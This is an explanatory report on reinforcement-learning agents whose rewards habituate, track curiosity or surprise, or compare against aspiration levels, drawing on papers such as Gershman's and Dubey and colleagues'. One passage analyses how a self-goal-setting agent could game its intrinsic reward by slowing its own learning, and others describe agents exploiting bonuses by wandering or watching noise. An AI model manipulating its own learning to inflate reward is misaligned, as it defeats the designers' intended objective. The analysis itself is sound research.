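The robot keeps alternating between A and B forever. In the long run, A brings it 6.67 per visit and B brings 4, an average of 5.33, whereas staying at A would eventually bring nothing. The robot collects 8 ordinary points per visit when it could have collected 10 by staying at A. Planning further ahead does not help, because alternating is better by the robot's own measure. Even if B gave only 1 point, the robot would leave A after four visits, because a fifth would bring only 0.63.

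The recovery keeps the robot moving. If the baselines never fell, the robot could draw a total of 10/0.5 = 20 from A and 12 from B, and after that neither feeder would attract it.

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) studies the general form of this problem. In its model, each option's reward is a base value minus a multiple of its satiation level, which rises with repeated use and falls with disuse. The formula works equally well for habituation, but the reason for switching between options is different. An agent that turns from food to water because it has eaten enough is looking after its needs, while the robot at the feeders gives up food for the sake of contrast.

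Even with a single baseline, an agent can be restless if it plans over a short window and ignores everything after it, because each decision then works like a short life in the previous table. A low discount factor alone does not cause this, because the scaling factor is positive for any γ below 1. Suppose a robot can take 1 point at each step, or skip a step and take 1.6 at the next, and that it always plans two steps ahead without discounting. With η = 0.5, the first reward in the plan counts half and the second counts in full, because a high first reward raises the baseline for the second. Taking 1 point twice scores 1.5, and skipping before taking scores 1.6, so the robot skips. It takes its 1.6 points at the next step, then faces the same choice again. By repeating this cycle, it averages 0.8 points per step, when it could have averaged 1 by never skipping.

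An agent that cannot see its baseline may compare rewards that were measured against different baselines. Suppose the two feeders now share one baseline, and the robot remembers only the last reward it got from each. It tries B first, when the baseline is 0, and records 6. Then it moves to A and receives 7 and 3.5 as the baseline climbs. Since 3.5 is less than 6, it goes back to B, but it now gets −2.25 there because the baseline is no longer 0. In this example the robot makes one pointless trip and then stays at A, so a hidden baseline keeps it switching only if something keeps moving the baseline.

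Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025), in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, encountered a version of this problem with an agent that explores by seeking large prediction errors. The agent's reward changes whenever its value estimates change, and it has no information about why. They therefore summarize those estimates for the agent by giving it the values at 16 sample points. Removing this input had different effects on different tasks, so the problem may be milder in practice than in theory. Naik and colleagues also found that, on a row of seven states, learners that subtracted a moving average improved much faster than ordinary ones but ended with slightly less accurate values, because the average kept shifting.

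A reward that is not proportional to the improvement can make an agent restless. If the robot at the dock counts rises above its baseline but ignores falls, it loses no reward by leaving and gains 0.5 by returning, so it leaves in order to come back. Rewarding the size of the error regardless of sign is worse, because the robot is then rewarded both for leaving and for returning.

*Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) points out that rewarding an agent for the size of its error also gives it a reason to avoid finishing. Suppose leaving a maze yields a single error of 4, while wandering inside yields an error of 0.5 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted errors from wandering forever add up to 5, so the agent does not leave. Griesbach and D'Eramo avoid this by having the agent seek the largest single discounted error on its path instead of the sum,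 so leaving is worth more than wandering.

Economists have found a related effect in models of habit formation, where people judge what they consume against what they are used to. *Utility Function and Optimum Consumption in the models with Habit Formation* (2009) calculates the best spending plan over 20 years for a consumer who compares each year only with the one before. With the non-linear response that such models typically assume, the best plan contains abrupt jumps. The jumps disappear only if the habit reflects every past year. Consumption then rises as habits form, levels off, and slowly declines.

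### Goals that lose their pull

In *Subjective functions* (posted December 2025, revised April 2026), Gershman wants the agent to be restless. An agent that picked the goal with the highest value would choose the nearest achievable one again and again, so he has the agent choose goals by expected prediction error, the discounted sum of future errors.

In his set-up, a goal is a state that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is in it. Let V be the true value of pursuing the goal and V̂ the agent's estimate of it. Each error is r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s), which is a reward plus a shaping term with V̂ in the role of φ. The shaping terms cancel as before, and the sum is

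U = V − V̂

For a fixed goal, V̂ at the starting state is the same number whatever the agent does next. An agent that maximises U therefore takes the same route to the goal as an ordinary one. The change shows up when it compares goals. Take a robot in the hallway with γ = 0.9, one step from the dock and two from the kitchen:

| Goal | True value | Estimated value | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
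| Dock | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 8.1 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Balcony, behind a locked door | 0 | 4 | −4 |

An ordinary robot would always choose the dock, but Gershman's robot would choose the kitchen because it has underestimated what it could achieve there. Once it learns the way, its estimate rises to 8.1 and the kitchen no longer offers any improvement, so the robot needs another goal. There is no gap between V and V̂ for goals that are too easy or that the robot correctly believes are out of reach.

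When the robot has mastered every goal in the flat, all the gaps are zero and it has no preference among them. Gershman therefore also considers a mixture of value and expected prediction error. He calls the mixing weight α, but w avoids confusion with the learning rate:

wV + (1 − w)(V − V̂) = V − (1 − w)V̂

With w = 0.5, the dock scores 4.5 and the kitchen 6.55, so the robot still goes to the kitchen. If w is above about 0.85, it prefers the dock from the start. Once it has mastered every goal, each scores w times its true value, and with any positive w the robot goes to the dock and stays there. Such an agent keeps moving between goals only while it still underestimates some of them. It soon runs out of these in a small flat, but might never do so in a large and changing world.

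The formula U = V − V̂ holds only if the estimates stay fixed, or nearly fixed, while the agent adds up its errors. Otherwise a state's estimated value can change between the step that adds it and the step that subtracts it, so the terms no longer cancel. In the cleaning robot's first days, the errors in the dusty room were 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. Their sum approaches 20, which is the reward of 10 divided by the learning rate of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the errors would add up to 100. An agent that pursued its errors across many mornings, and had some control over its own learning, would therefore gain by learning slowly.

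Gershman considers two ways an agent that sets its own goals might cheat. If it declared every state rewarding, he argues, its estimates would soon rise to match and the errors would vanish. If it slowed its learning to keep the errors large, it would perform worse and lose value. The first argument is sound as long as the agent keeps updating its estimates. The second assumes that slow estimates mean poor performance, but an agent could perform well while its estimates lag. A robot that had learned the way to the kitchen perfectly but kept its estimate of the kitchen at 3.1 would lose no value and would expect the same gap of 5 indefinitely. Gershman's agent cannot do this because it chooses only its goals, but an agent able to alter its own learning could.

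Comparing goals is also difficult in practice, because the agent has to predict how far its estimates fall short of the truth. If it knew that, it could correct them at once. It would need some indirect sign, such as how much it had recently improved at similar goals. Gershman presents no simulation and writes that the framework is "not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm".

His support comes from studies of people and animals that other researchers ran for other purposes. In one, children aged four and five who had to fetch a pencil mostly took one within reach, while those told to make a game of it tended to jump for the high ones. That fits an agent that looks for something to get better at, though the children may have jumped simply because it was fun. He also uses the theory to explain why some people avoid medical tests and why pigeons will give up food for advance news of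 whether food is coming. It predicts avoidance when estimates are too optimistic and curiosity when they are too pessimistic, so almost any result can be made to fit unless an experimenter measures the estimates separately.

The preference for rising sequences fits his formula less well than he suggests. He reasons that errors track the rate at which value is rising, so an agent that pursues errors should prefer improvement. But if the estimates are frozen, two sequences that begin in the same state have the same V̂, so the agent prefers the one with the higher discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, the falling sequence 2, 1, 0 is worth 2.9 and the rising sequence 0, 1, 2 is worth 2.52, so his agent would choose the falling one. The preference for rising sequences appears in a different model, where the baseline moves during the sequence and the agent has a short time horizon.

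The closest experiments are in *Biasing Exploration towards Positive Error for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Parker and Sheppard, 2025). The agents choose most actions by estimated value. The rest of the time they explore, favouring the actions whose latest prediction error was most positive. As the estimates improve, that error shrinks and exploration shifts to the next most promising action, much as a mastered goal becomes less attractive in Gershman's theory.

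Parker and Sheppard tested their agents in a small maze with two exits, where each step subtracted a point. The near exit scored 2 on their scale, and the far one, behind a wall with a single gap, scored 4. By the end of training, agents that explored towards positive errors averaged more than 3.8, while agents that explored at random had a negative average. In a choice among ten slot machines, the error-seeking agents finished with an average reward of 7.2 per step, compared with 6.5 for the random explorers. They also did better on two of three standard control tasks and tied on the third. Part of the lead may come from tuning, because Parker and Sheppard adjusted the strength of the bias towards positive errors for these tasks, and random exploration has no equivalent setting.

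They also reduced exploration as training went on, from half of all steps to 1 per cent in the maze. By the end, their agents pursued ordinary reward almost all the time and could settle on the far exit like any other learner.

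## Can an agent rewarded for surprise run out of things to do?

A *curiosity bonus* is a reward for surprise, usually the size of the error in an agent's model's prediction of the next observation. It can be the agent's only reward or be added to the reward for a task. The bonus is large in unfamiliar places and shrinks as the model learns them, which pushes the agent to move on. Programmers use it when a task's rewards are so rare that an agent acting at random might never find one.

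The signed errors in Gershman's design largely cancel along the agent's path. Bonuses based on the size of each error can't cancel, because size is never negative. Their total grows for as long as the agent keeps making errors, which depends on what it observes.

### A lamp and a coin

Suppose a robot can watch a lamp that is always on, or a machine that tosses a fair coin at every step. The robot predicts a number between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for "on" or "heads", and its reward is the squared error. It starts by predicting 0.5 for both.

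Each look at the lamp moves the prediction halfway to 1. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0156 and so on, and even an endless series of them adds up to only 0.33. For the coin, 0.5 is already the best prediction. It is wrong by 0.5 whichever way the coin lands, so every toss gives a squared error of 0.25. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5 for watching the coin and 0.32 for watching the lamp. A robot rewarded for the signed error would gain 0.5 on heads and lose 0.5 on tails, so its average reward from the coin would be zero.

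If the robot predicts some other number q for the coin, its average squared error is

½(1 − q)² + ½q² = 0.25 + (q − 0.5)²

The 0.25 comes from the coin's randomness, which learning cannot remove. The rest comes from the robot's wrong estimate of the odds. A robot that starts at q = 0.8 has an average error of 0.34, which falls to 0.25 as the robot learns.

*Learning progress* rewards this fall in error instead of the error itself, so the total reward is the first error minus the last. The robot that starts at 0.8 can earn a total of 0.09 from the coin, and nothing more once it knows the odds. The lamp yields a total of 0.25.

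*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for surprise measured in bits. On average, an observation's surprise equals the information it gives about how the world works plus the randomness that would remain if the agent already knew how the world works. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The agent has only 1 bit to learn about which coin it has, however many tosses it watches. But if the coin is fair, every toss still gives 1 bit of surprise after the agent has worked that out.

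### From 1991 to 2018

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces both rewards to two papers that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. In one, the reward is the raw prediction error, and in the other it is the reduction in that error.

Deep-learning researchers went back to rewarding raw prediction error because it took little compute. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which predicts a summary of the next image instead of every pixel. A network learns to produce the summary by predicting the agent's action from the images before and after it. The summary should therefore keep whatever the agent can influence and drop distractions such as leaves moving in the wind.

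In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) then trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games. The agents received no points and no signal that a game had ended. Agents using Pathak's kind of summary still scored higher than random players in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, losing brings back the original wall, which the agent can already predict, so it learned to keep the ball in play. When curious agents controlled both sides of Pong, the rallies grew so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

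These agents avoided ending the game because a new one would have been predictable and so given them little reward. An agent trained to maximise game points might also have kept the ball in play, but to get more points.

### The noisy television

A television showing static works like the coin. Burda and colleagues had not noticed agents getting stuck on randomness in their games, so they built a 3D maze of nine rooms to test for it. The room farthest from the start held a reward of 1, and the agent could move forward, turn left or right, or do nothing. The agent never found the reward without a curiosity bonus, but with one it typically learned to reach it every time.

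The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, even with Pathak's kind of summary, which offers little protection against noise that the agent itself causes. Some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently, so the distraction could be overcome, at least by agents that also had a goal to find.

An agent can find an equivalent of the television even if nobody has added one to its environment. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge that went back and forth between two rooms. The version of the game used in the paper sometimes repeated the player's last action, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next.

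Even a world with no randomness can look random to an agent that sees only part of it. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) tested the Intrinsic Curiosity Module in chains of small rooms where the agent saw only what was in front of it. Turning round revealed things outside the previous view, so it kept producing prediction errors. Agents using the module spent more of their time turning and less moving forward than agents with a noise-resistant bonus. In the six-room version, the module's agents had lost almost all their advantage over agents with no curiosity.

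### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues still rewarded prediction error but changed what the agent has to predict. Their method, *random network distillation*, uses a neural network with fixed random weights to turn each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to produce the same list, and its error is the bonus. This error shrinks as observations become familiar. An agent watching coin tosses sees only two pictures, heads and tails. Once both are familiar, neither gives much of a bonus, even if their order is unpredictable.

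That does not help if the television shows a new picture every time. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested this in a maze where the agent carried a television and could watch it at any time. Random network distillation still gave its largest bonuses for watching.

Burda and colleagues' main test was Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer collects keys and avoids deadly obstacles across the 24 rooms of the first level. Agents trained on the bonus alone consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. They scored points by picking up objects along the way, but their scores did not stay high. Once picking up objects became repetitive, the agents had no reason to keep doing it. When the game's own points were added to the bonus, agents averaged 8,152 points. Agents without the bonus averaged 2,497, and the average human score was 4,753.

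Burda and colleagues also observed that after an agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, so the second network remains bad at predicting them.

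Two details of the design may have contributed to this behavior. The curiosity return carried on after a game over, so the only penalty for dying was having to walk back through familiar rooms. The program also divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much the curiosity returns varied, which can partly offset a fading bonus. Burda and colleagues did not measure how often the behavior occurred or test what caused it, but the behavior shows that an agent can keep acting after it has collected all the task rewards it knows how to get.

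### Do noise-resistant agents settle?

Recent designs return to learning progress, which should run out when there is nothing left to learn. The difficulty is measuring it. Bhaskara and Wang built a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In half of the grid the patterns were fixed, and in the other half they changed at random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent's model predicted the fixed patterns:

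| What the agent was rewarded for | Average error on the fixed patterns |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Error above an estimated noise level | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for raw error moved into the random half within a few thousand steps and stayed there. Its error of 7.07 is what a model would get on purely random patterns, so it had learned nothing useful about the fixed ones. Rewarding the fall in error worked much better, but still worse than moving at random, because the fall measured over a single update is very noisy. Bhaskara and Wang's method trains another network to estimate how much error will remain after learning, and rewards only the error above that estimate. In the last 5,000 steps, this agent spent 71 per cent of its time among the fixed patterns,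 compared with 43 per cent for an agent moving at random. None of the agents had finished learning by then, so the experiment does not show what they would have done afterwards.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tracks the reward until it runs out. The method trains one network to predict the next observation and another to estimate how large the error was before the latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the current error. In a test with handwritten digits, one image always led to itself and another led to a randomly chosen digit. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. A rival method that estimates the noise and subtracts it took about 400 steps and temporarily favoured the random digits.

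In Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues found that the reward decayed as the agent ran out of new places, then jumped after about 20 million steps when it entered a region it had never seen. The curiosity reward in this kind of agent can therefore fade and return. Resistance to noise also has a drawback, which is that the agent explores less when there is no noise. In a simulated car task without noise, it visited 77 per cent of the possible situations, while the best alternative visited 91 per cent. With noise, it visited 67 per cent, more than any alternative.

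The reward can therefore run out, but an agent with no other reward then has no reason to prefer resting over wandering or even watching static. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example of this indifference. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, but doing so turns off a display of random digits and colors. If the agent doesn't inspect the machine, it keeps the display and has to wait for the alarm.

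An agent rewarded for surprise keeps the display, whatever its discount factor. An agent rewarded for information can gain an average of 2 bits in this example, 1 from learning whether the alarm rings and an average of 1 from learning when. If it discounts the future, it inspects the machine to get the information sooner. If it does not discount, all policies tie, because waiting long enough also yields 2 bits on average.

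Blad and colleagues observed near-indifference in a trained agent. Their bonus measures whether an observation pushes the model's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. Random observations push in inconsistent directions, so their effects mostly cancel. The agent chose among four groups of images, whose labels were between 0 and 75 per cent noise. An agent rewarded for prediction error heavily favoured the noisiest group, while the agent trained with the new bonus sampled all four almost equally. Training also rewarded this agent for varying its choices, which would produce roughly the same result if no group offered a much larger bonus than the others. The agent did not favour noise, but it still spent most of its time on groups with partly random labels.

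Making the reward vanish exactly is also difficult in theory. Elmoznino and colleagues consider agents that use a pretrained sequence model, the type of system behind chatbots, to judge how much they learn from each observation. They prove that no reward calculated from finitely many of the model's predictions matches the true information gain in every environment. Their best candidate compares how well the model predicts the rest of an episode with and without an observation. But a robot's current position helps predict its next one, even when the model already represents the world's rules exactly. In a partly random world, such observations therefore still earn some reward after there is nothing left to learn about the rules.

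Designers often do not want curiosity to run out. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) adds a prediction-error bonus to agents that combine vision and language, and reports that the bonus vanishes early in training, which it calls "curiosity drain". Its remedy makes the agent revisit familiar states and predict them in finer visual detail. Other designs reward the agent for whatever it has not yet seen in the current episode, so it can earn the bonus again in each new episode. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, compares one such bonus with satiation.

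### Agents that avoid surprise

The opposite design rewards an agent for observations it finds predictable. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) alternates between training a model of how likely each observation is and training the policy to seek the likelier ones. Without any task reward, its agents learned to play Tetris and the shooting game Doom, keep a simulated humanoid from falling over, and escape enemies in a maze.

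The *dark-room problem* is a familiar objection to the idea that minds minimise surprise. If predictability is all that matters, an agent should find a dark, silent room and stay there. In this report's terms, it would stay and probably rest.

An agent that avoids surprise may still have things to do, because its environment can change even when it does nothing. Tetris pieces keep falling, and a player who does nothing soon faces a messy pile and then the end of the game. Clearing rows keeps the board in a familiar condition. All four of Berseth and colleagues' examples have a disturbance of this kind, so they show that avoiding surprise can take a lot of work, but not that an agent would leave a dark room where nothing ever happened.

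Another reply is that a dark room would be surprising to a creature that expects to eat. For example, a robot's model might give a flat battery a probability of 1 in 128, or 7 bits of surprise. A lit hallway with a charger has four equally likely views, or 2 bits per step. The dark room has only one view and gives no surprise at first, but once the battery is flat, every step there brings 7 bits, so over a long run the robot meets less surprise in the hallway.

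This works only if the robot's expectations are fixed. If its model learns from experience, a battery that stays flat becomes normal and the surprise fades towards zero, so the robot loses its incentive to keep the battery charged. Fixed expectations avoid this, but then the designer has effectively specified what condition to maintain, and the robot's behaviour no longer comes from a preference for predictability alone.

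Designers can also combine the preference for predictability with an ordinary reward, which gives the agent a reason to leave the dark room. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) did this in a simulation of energy pricing. A weight of about 0.12 on predictability worked best. The agent still pursued its energy goal, and energy use was steadier than with an agent trained on that goal alone.

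## How does habituation change what an agent does?

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, built habituation into the reward of agents that searched for food in small simulated worlds. Agents collected more food when their reward depended on expectations and comparisons, which the researchers think may explain why people get "trapped in a cycle of never-ending wants and desires". That explanation doesn't distinguish habituation from comparison, though the two had quite different effects on the agents.

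### A reward with three parts

These agents store a value for each action in each state, written Q. It is the return they expect if they take that action and then act as well as they know how. The designer wants them to collect an ordinary reward r, but they learn from a different number:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

The first term is the ordinary reward. The second subtracts the agent's expectation, which rises as the agent learns, so this is the habituation term. The third subtracts ρ (rho), an aspiration level that the designer sets. Here ρ is only subtracted, and the agent does not use it to decide when to stop. The three weights lie between 0 and 1.

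Suppose all three weights are 1, Q is 0.6 and ρ is 0.9. A step that earns 1 point then gives f = 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5, and a step that earns nothing gives 0 − 0.6 − 0.9 = −1.5. Dubey and colleagues treat f as a rough stand-in for the agent's momentary happiness. "Felt reward" below means only f.

Seven types of agent follow from the choice of which weights are above zero: reward-only, expectation-only, comparison-only, three pairs, and all three together.

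The first world is a grid of 7 by 7 squares with walls. One square holds food, which gives 1 point for every step the agent spends there. Two squares hold poison, which subtracts a point, and two are sinkholes that are hard to leave. A tenth of the agent's moves don't go in the direction it chose. The best route to the food takes about 12 steps, and the agent's lifetime is 2,500 steps. In this *one-time learning* task, an agent that finds the food can stay on it. In the *lifetime learning* version, which lasts 12,500 steps, the program moves the agent to a random square each time it reaches the food.

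Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with different aspiration levels, learning rates and amounts of random exploration. They scored each agent by the ordinary reward it collected, averaged over 100 worlds, and reported the best agent of each type.

| Agent | One-time learning | Lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1,322 | 383 |
| Expectation only | 1,447 | 385 |
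| Comparison only | 2,097 | 772 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 | 757 |
| All three | 2,067 | 752 |

Comparison accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Comparison-only agents have an extra parameter to tune, so the search gave them more chances to do well, but luck is unlikely to explain a lead of 775 points.

### Why comparison helps

Dubey and colleagues explain the result with a corridor of four states. The agent starts at one end and the food is at the other. The agent can move left, move right or stay. Every Q-value starts at zero.

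A reward-only agent learns nothing until it reaches the food, because every action earns a reward of 0 and every value stays at 0. It wanders at random and takes 18 steps on average to get there. A comparison-only agent with ρ = 0.95 gets −0.95 for its first unrewarded step, so the value of that action drops below zero. Untried actions are still at zero and now look better, so the agent keeps trying new ones until it reaches the food, where it gets 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 per step and stays.

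The comparison-only agent has the same goal as the reward-only agent. Subtracting the same aspiration level, ρ, at every step of an endless task lowers every policy's return by ρ/(1 − γ) and leaves their order unchanged. Adding ρ/(1 − γ) to all the agent's values makes it identical, step for step, to an ordinary learner that starts by expecting a return of ρ/(1 − γ) from every action. Dubey and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so an aspiration level of 0.9 equals a starting expectation of 90 points, when the food can give at most 100. The agent explores because its returns fall short of this expectation everywhere it goes.

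Programmers have long used high starting values to encourage exploration. Dubey and colleagues write that comparison did not reduce to this technique in a supplementary test. Algebraically, however, comparison with a fixed aspiration level does reduce to it if the starting value is exactly ρ/(1 − γ), so their result may depend on the starting values they tried.

### Habituated agents stay

Expectation-only agents beat reward-only agents by 125 points in the one-time task, but this is not evidence that habituation helped. The first two terms of f add up to (w₁ + w₂)r − w₂Q. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change an agent's choices, so only w₂ affects them, and agents with both terms behave the same as agents with the expectation term alone. Yet Dubey and colleagues report 1,322 for the best agent with both terms and 1,447 for the best with expectation alone, so chance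 can produce a gap of 125.

In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) ran a similar search in simpler worlds with only the agent and its food. The two types tied there, at 1,973.1 points each.

What habituation does at the food follows from a short calculation. Suppose w₂ = 1, the other weights are zero, and staying earns 1 point per step. Learning stops changing Q when

Q = (1 − Q) + γQ, so Q = 1/(2 − γ)

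With γ = 0.9, Q settles at 0.91 and the felt reward at 1 − 0.91 = 0.09. With the γ of 0.99 that Dubey and colleagues used, Q settles at 0.99 and the felt reward at 0.01, so the agent has got used to 99 per cent of its reward.

The habituated agent still stays on the food, because staying is worth 0.99, about twice as much as leaving. If it steps off, it earns 0, and its best next move is to step back on, which is worth 0.99. The value L of leaving therefore settles where L = (0 − L) + 0.99 × 0.99, so L = 0.49. Gershman's agent, which pursues prediction errors when it chooses its goals, would have stopped pursuing the food by now.

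This would not change if joy and distress were the prediction errors themselves, as *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) proposes. Even the reward-only agent stays on food it fully predicts, just as the robot stays at the dock.

Habituation of this kind does change one thing about what the agent wants. For any action, the settled value is

Q = (w₂r + γ × best next Q)/(1 + w₂)

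Apart from the scale of the reward, an ordinary learner with a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂) would compute the same thing. With w₂ = 1, a γ of 0.99 becomes 0.495, so the habituated agent gives much less weight to later rewards. Offered 1 point now or 3 points after two unrewarded steps, an ordinary agent waits, because it values the 3 points at 3 × 0.99² = 2.94. The habituated agent values them at 3 × 0.495² = 0.74 and takes the 1 point.

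The moving baseline derived earlier had no such effect. The expectation term here does, because it subtracts the value of the agent's whole future from the reward of a single step. Dubey and colleagues chose this to model short-sighted expectations.

### When the food moves

Habituation becomes useful when the world changes. In the next experiment, the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps of the agent's 5,000-step life. The table also includes Petrowski and Gašić's results but omits the pain signal, the main subject of their study.

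| Agent | Dubey and colleagues, food moves | Petrowski and Gašić, food stays | Petrowski and Gašić, food moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 840 | 1,859 | 1,587 |
| Expectation only | 1,483 | 1,973 | 2,371 |
| Comparison only | 2,669 | 2,272 | 4,171 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,846 | 2,291 | 4,194 |

Habituation on its own raised the score by 77 per cent in one study and 49 per cent in the other. Adding it to comparison-only agents raised their scores by much less, about 7 per cent and 1 per cent respectively.

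The reason is how fast an agent gives up on an empty square. Dubey and colleagues report that the value of the food square settles at 100 for a reward-only agent, 5 for a comparison-only agent with ρ = 0.95, and 1.04 for an agent with both extra terms. The other figures below follow from their update rule, with a learning rate of 0.1 and each active weight at 1, when the food vanishes and the agent waits where the food was.

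| Agent | Felt reward on the food | Value of the food square | Steps to lose half that value | Steps to fall below an untried action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1 | 100 | 693 | never |
| Expectation only | 0.01 | 0.99 | 7 | never |
| Comparison only | 0.05 | 5 | 26 | 52 |
| Expectation and comparison | 0.01 | 1.04 | 3 | 7 |

The reward-only agent has built up a large value that shrinks by 0.1% per step. In the corridor, the food moved from one end to the other at step 50, and the agent still had not found it at step 100. Habituation keeps the stored value small and makes the perceived loss large, so the value falls sharply within a few steps. Without comparison, however, it falls only towards zero, the value of untried actions, so the agent has no incentive to try a new part of the grid. Comparison pushes the value below zero, which makes the agent search elsewhere.

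A habituated agent leaves a feeding spot sooner once the food is gone, but habituation gives it no reason to leave while food is still there.

Expectations can also be too strong. When Dubey and colleagues varied w₂, the weight on expectations, in the expectation-only agents, those with an intermediate weight collected the most food. Agents with low or high weights did poorly, although felt rewards were high at low weights and very negative at high weights.

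### When food is rare

Habituation helped again in a larger, 13-by-13 grid, where the agent had to repeatedly find its way to the food from random places. Reward-only and expectation-only agents did very badly. Comparison-only agents averaged 103 points, agents with both expectation and comparison terms averaged 130, and agents with all three terms averaged 134.

To see what was going wrong, Dubey and colleagues removed the poison and sinkholes and always returned the agent to its starting square after it ate. One comparison-only agent learned to avoid the food. From the square next to the food, the agent took three steps to reach it instead of one. It was delaying its return to the start, an unrewarded square it had visited so often that the square's value had become very negative.

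The expectation term limits how far such values can fall. If a comparison-only agent keeps revisiting an unrewarded square, its value for that square approaches −ρ/(1 − γ), which is −100ρ. With an expectation term of equal weight, the limit is −ρ/(2 − γ), or about −ρ. Once Q is negative, r − Q is positive for an unrewarded step because getting nothing is better than the agent expected, so habituation counteracts dissatisfaction here.

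The comparison-only agent's aversion can also wear off. In the corridor, with an aspiration level of 0.6 where 0.2 would have been best, the agent chose the wrong actions at step 60 but the right ones again by step 100, as one would expect if comparison changes only the course of learning. In the simplified grid, lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through life improved the comparison-only agents' average from 132 to 145, which Dubey and colleagues also give as the figure for agents with both terms.

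### Dissatisfaction that buys nothing

The best aspiration level, ρ, was 0.9 when the agent could stay on the food and 0.05 when it had to keep finding it again, so a designer has to know the agent's environment to choose ρ well. If ρ is too low, the agent gets a positive felt reward anywhere. At ρ = −0.1, for example, every empty square gives a felt reward of 0.1, and the agent will probably never find the food. If ρ is too high, everything the agent tries acquires a very negative value, and the agent can learn a poor policy.

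Dubey and colleagues also tested aspiration levels on ten slot machines. The best machine paid 1 point on average, and each machine's payouts varied widely around its average. When the other nine averaged between −1 and 0.9, agents with a fixed aspiration level collected 4,649 points in 5,000 pulls, compared with 4,384 for reward-only agents. The best fixed level was 3.5, far more than any machine paid on average. Agents whose aspiration level rose in stages to 3.5 collected 4,796 points.

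When the other machines averaged between 0.87 and 0.97, the advantage disappeared. Even the worst machine paid only 0.13 less than the best, so the agents had little to gain from exploring. Reward-only agents collected 4,792 points, and agents with a fixed aspiration level of 3.5 collected 4,786. The second group earned about 0.96 points per pull, but their high aspiration level kept their felt reward negative throughout, at about −2.5. Dubey and colleagues compare this to the *paradox of choice*, in which people with many good options end up less satisfied.

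In another version, the machines' averages drifted all the time. The best agents began with an aspiration level of 1.5 that rose by 0.005 at every step, reaching 26.5 by the end of their lives. They collected 34,609 points, compared with 32,220 for reward-only agents and 30,880 for agents with a fixed level. Their felt reward kept falling while their total points grew.

This agent's baseline rose at a rate the designers had chosen by trial and error, regardless of what the agent experienced. Even so, the agent comes closest to the popular picture of a creature that enjoys what it has less as it gets more. The designers left the expectation term out of the slot-machine experiments because agents that had it performed about the same as reward-only agents.

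The dissatisfaction may not have been necessary either. Dubey and colleagues also tested an established method called *upper confidence bound*, which adds a bonus to options that the agent has tried less often. It collected 4,876 points with the widely spaced machines, more than any agent with an aspiration level. But it did worse than those agents after the machines suddenly changed, which its standard form does not handle.

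### A scale with few marks

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker gave a different reason why evolution might favour relative rewards. As Dubey and colleagues summarise it, their argument assumes that there are limits to how good or bad a creature can feel, and that it cannot tell very similar feelings apart.

Suppose an animal can distinguish ten levels of felt reward, and patches of food hold anything from 0 to 1,000 calories. On a fixed scale, each level covers 100 calories, so patches of 420 and 480 calories feel the same. If the animal lives in a valley where every patch holds between 400 and 500 calories, the scale can adapt so that each level covers 10 calories. The two patches are then six levels apart, and the animal can pick the one with more calories.

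The drawback is that feelings from different valleys are no longer comparable. In a poor valley, where patches hold between 0 and 100 calories, an 80-calorie patch feels as good as the 480-calorie patch did.

The argument explains why a signal might adapt, but not why the animal would leave the best patch in its valley. It also applies less clearly to software, which can store a reward with many digits. Dubey and colleagues see their explanation as an addition to this argument, because their agents benefit from relative rewards without any such limit on the rewards they can distinguish.

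### The same trade in people

Habituation moves the zero point of the reward scale, and *range adaptation* also stretches or shrinks the scale to fit the rewards on offer. Researchers have looked for range adaptation in people who learn to choose between options.

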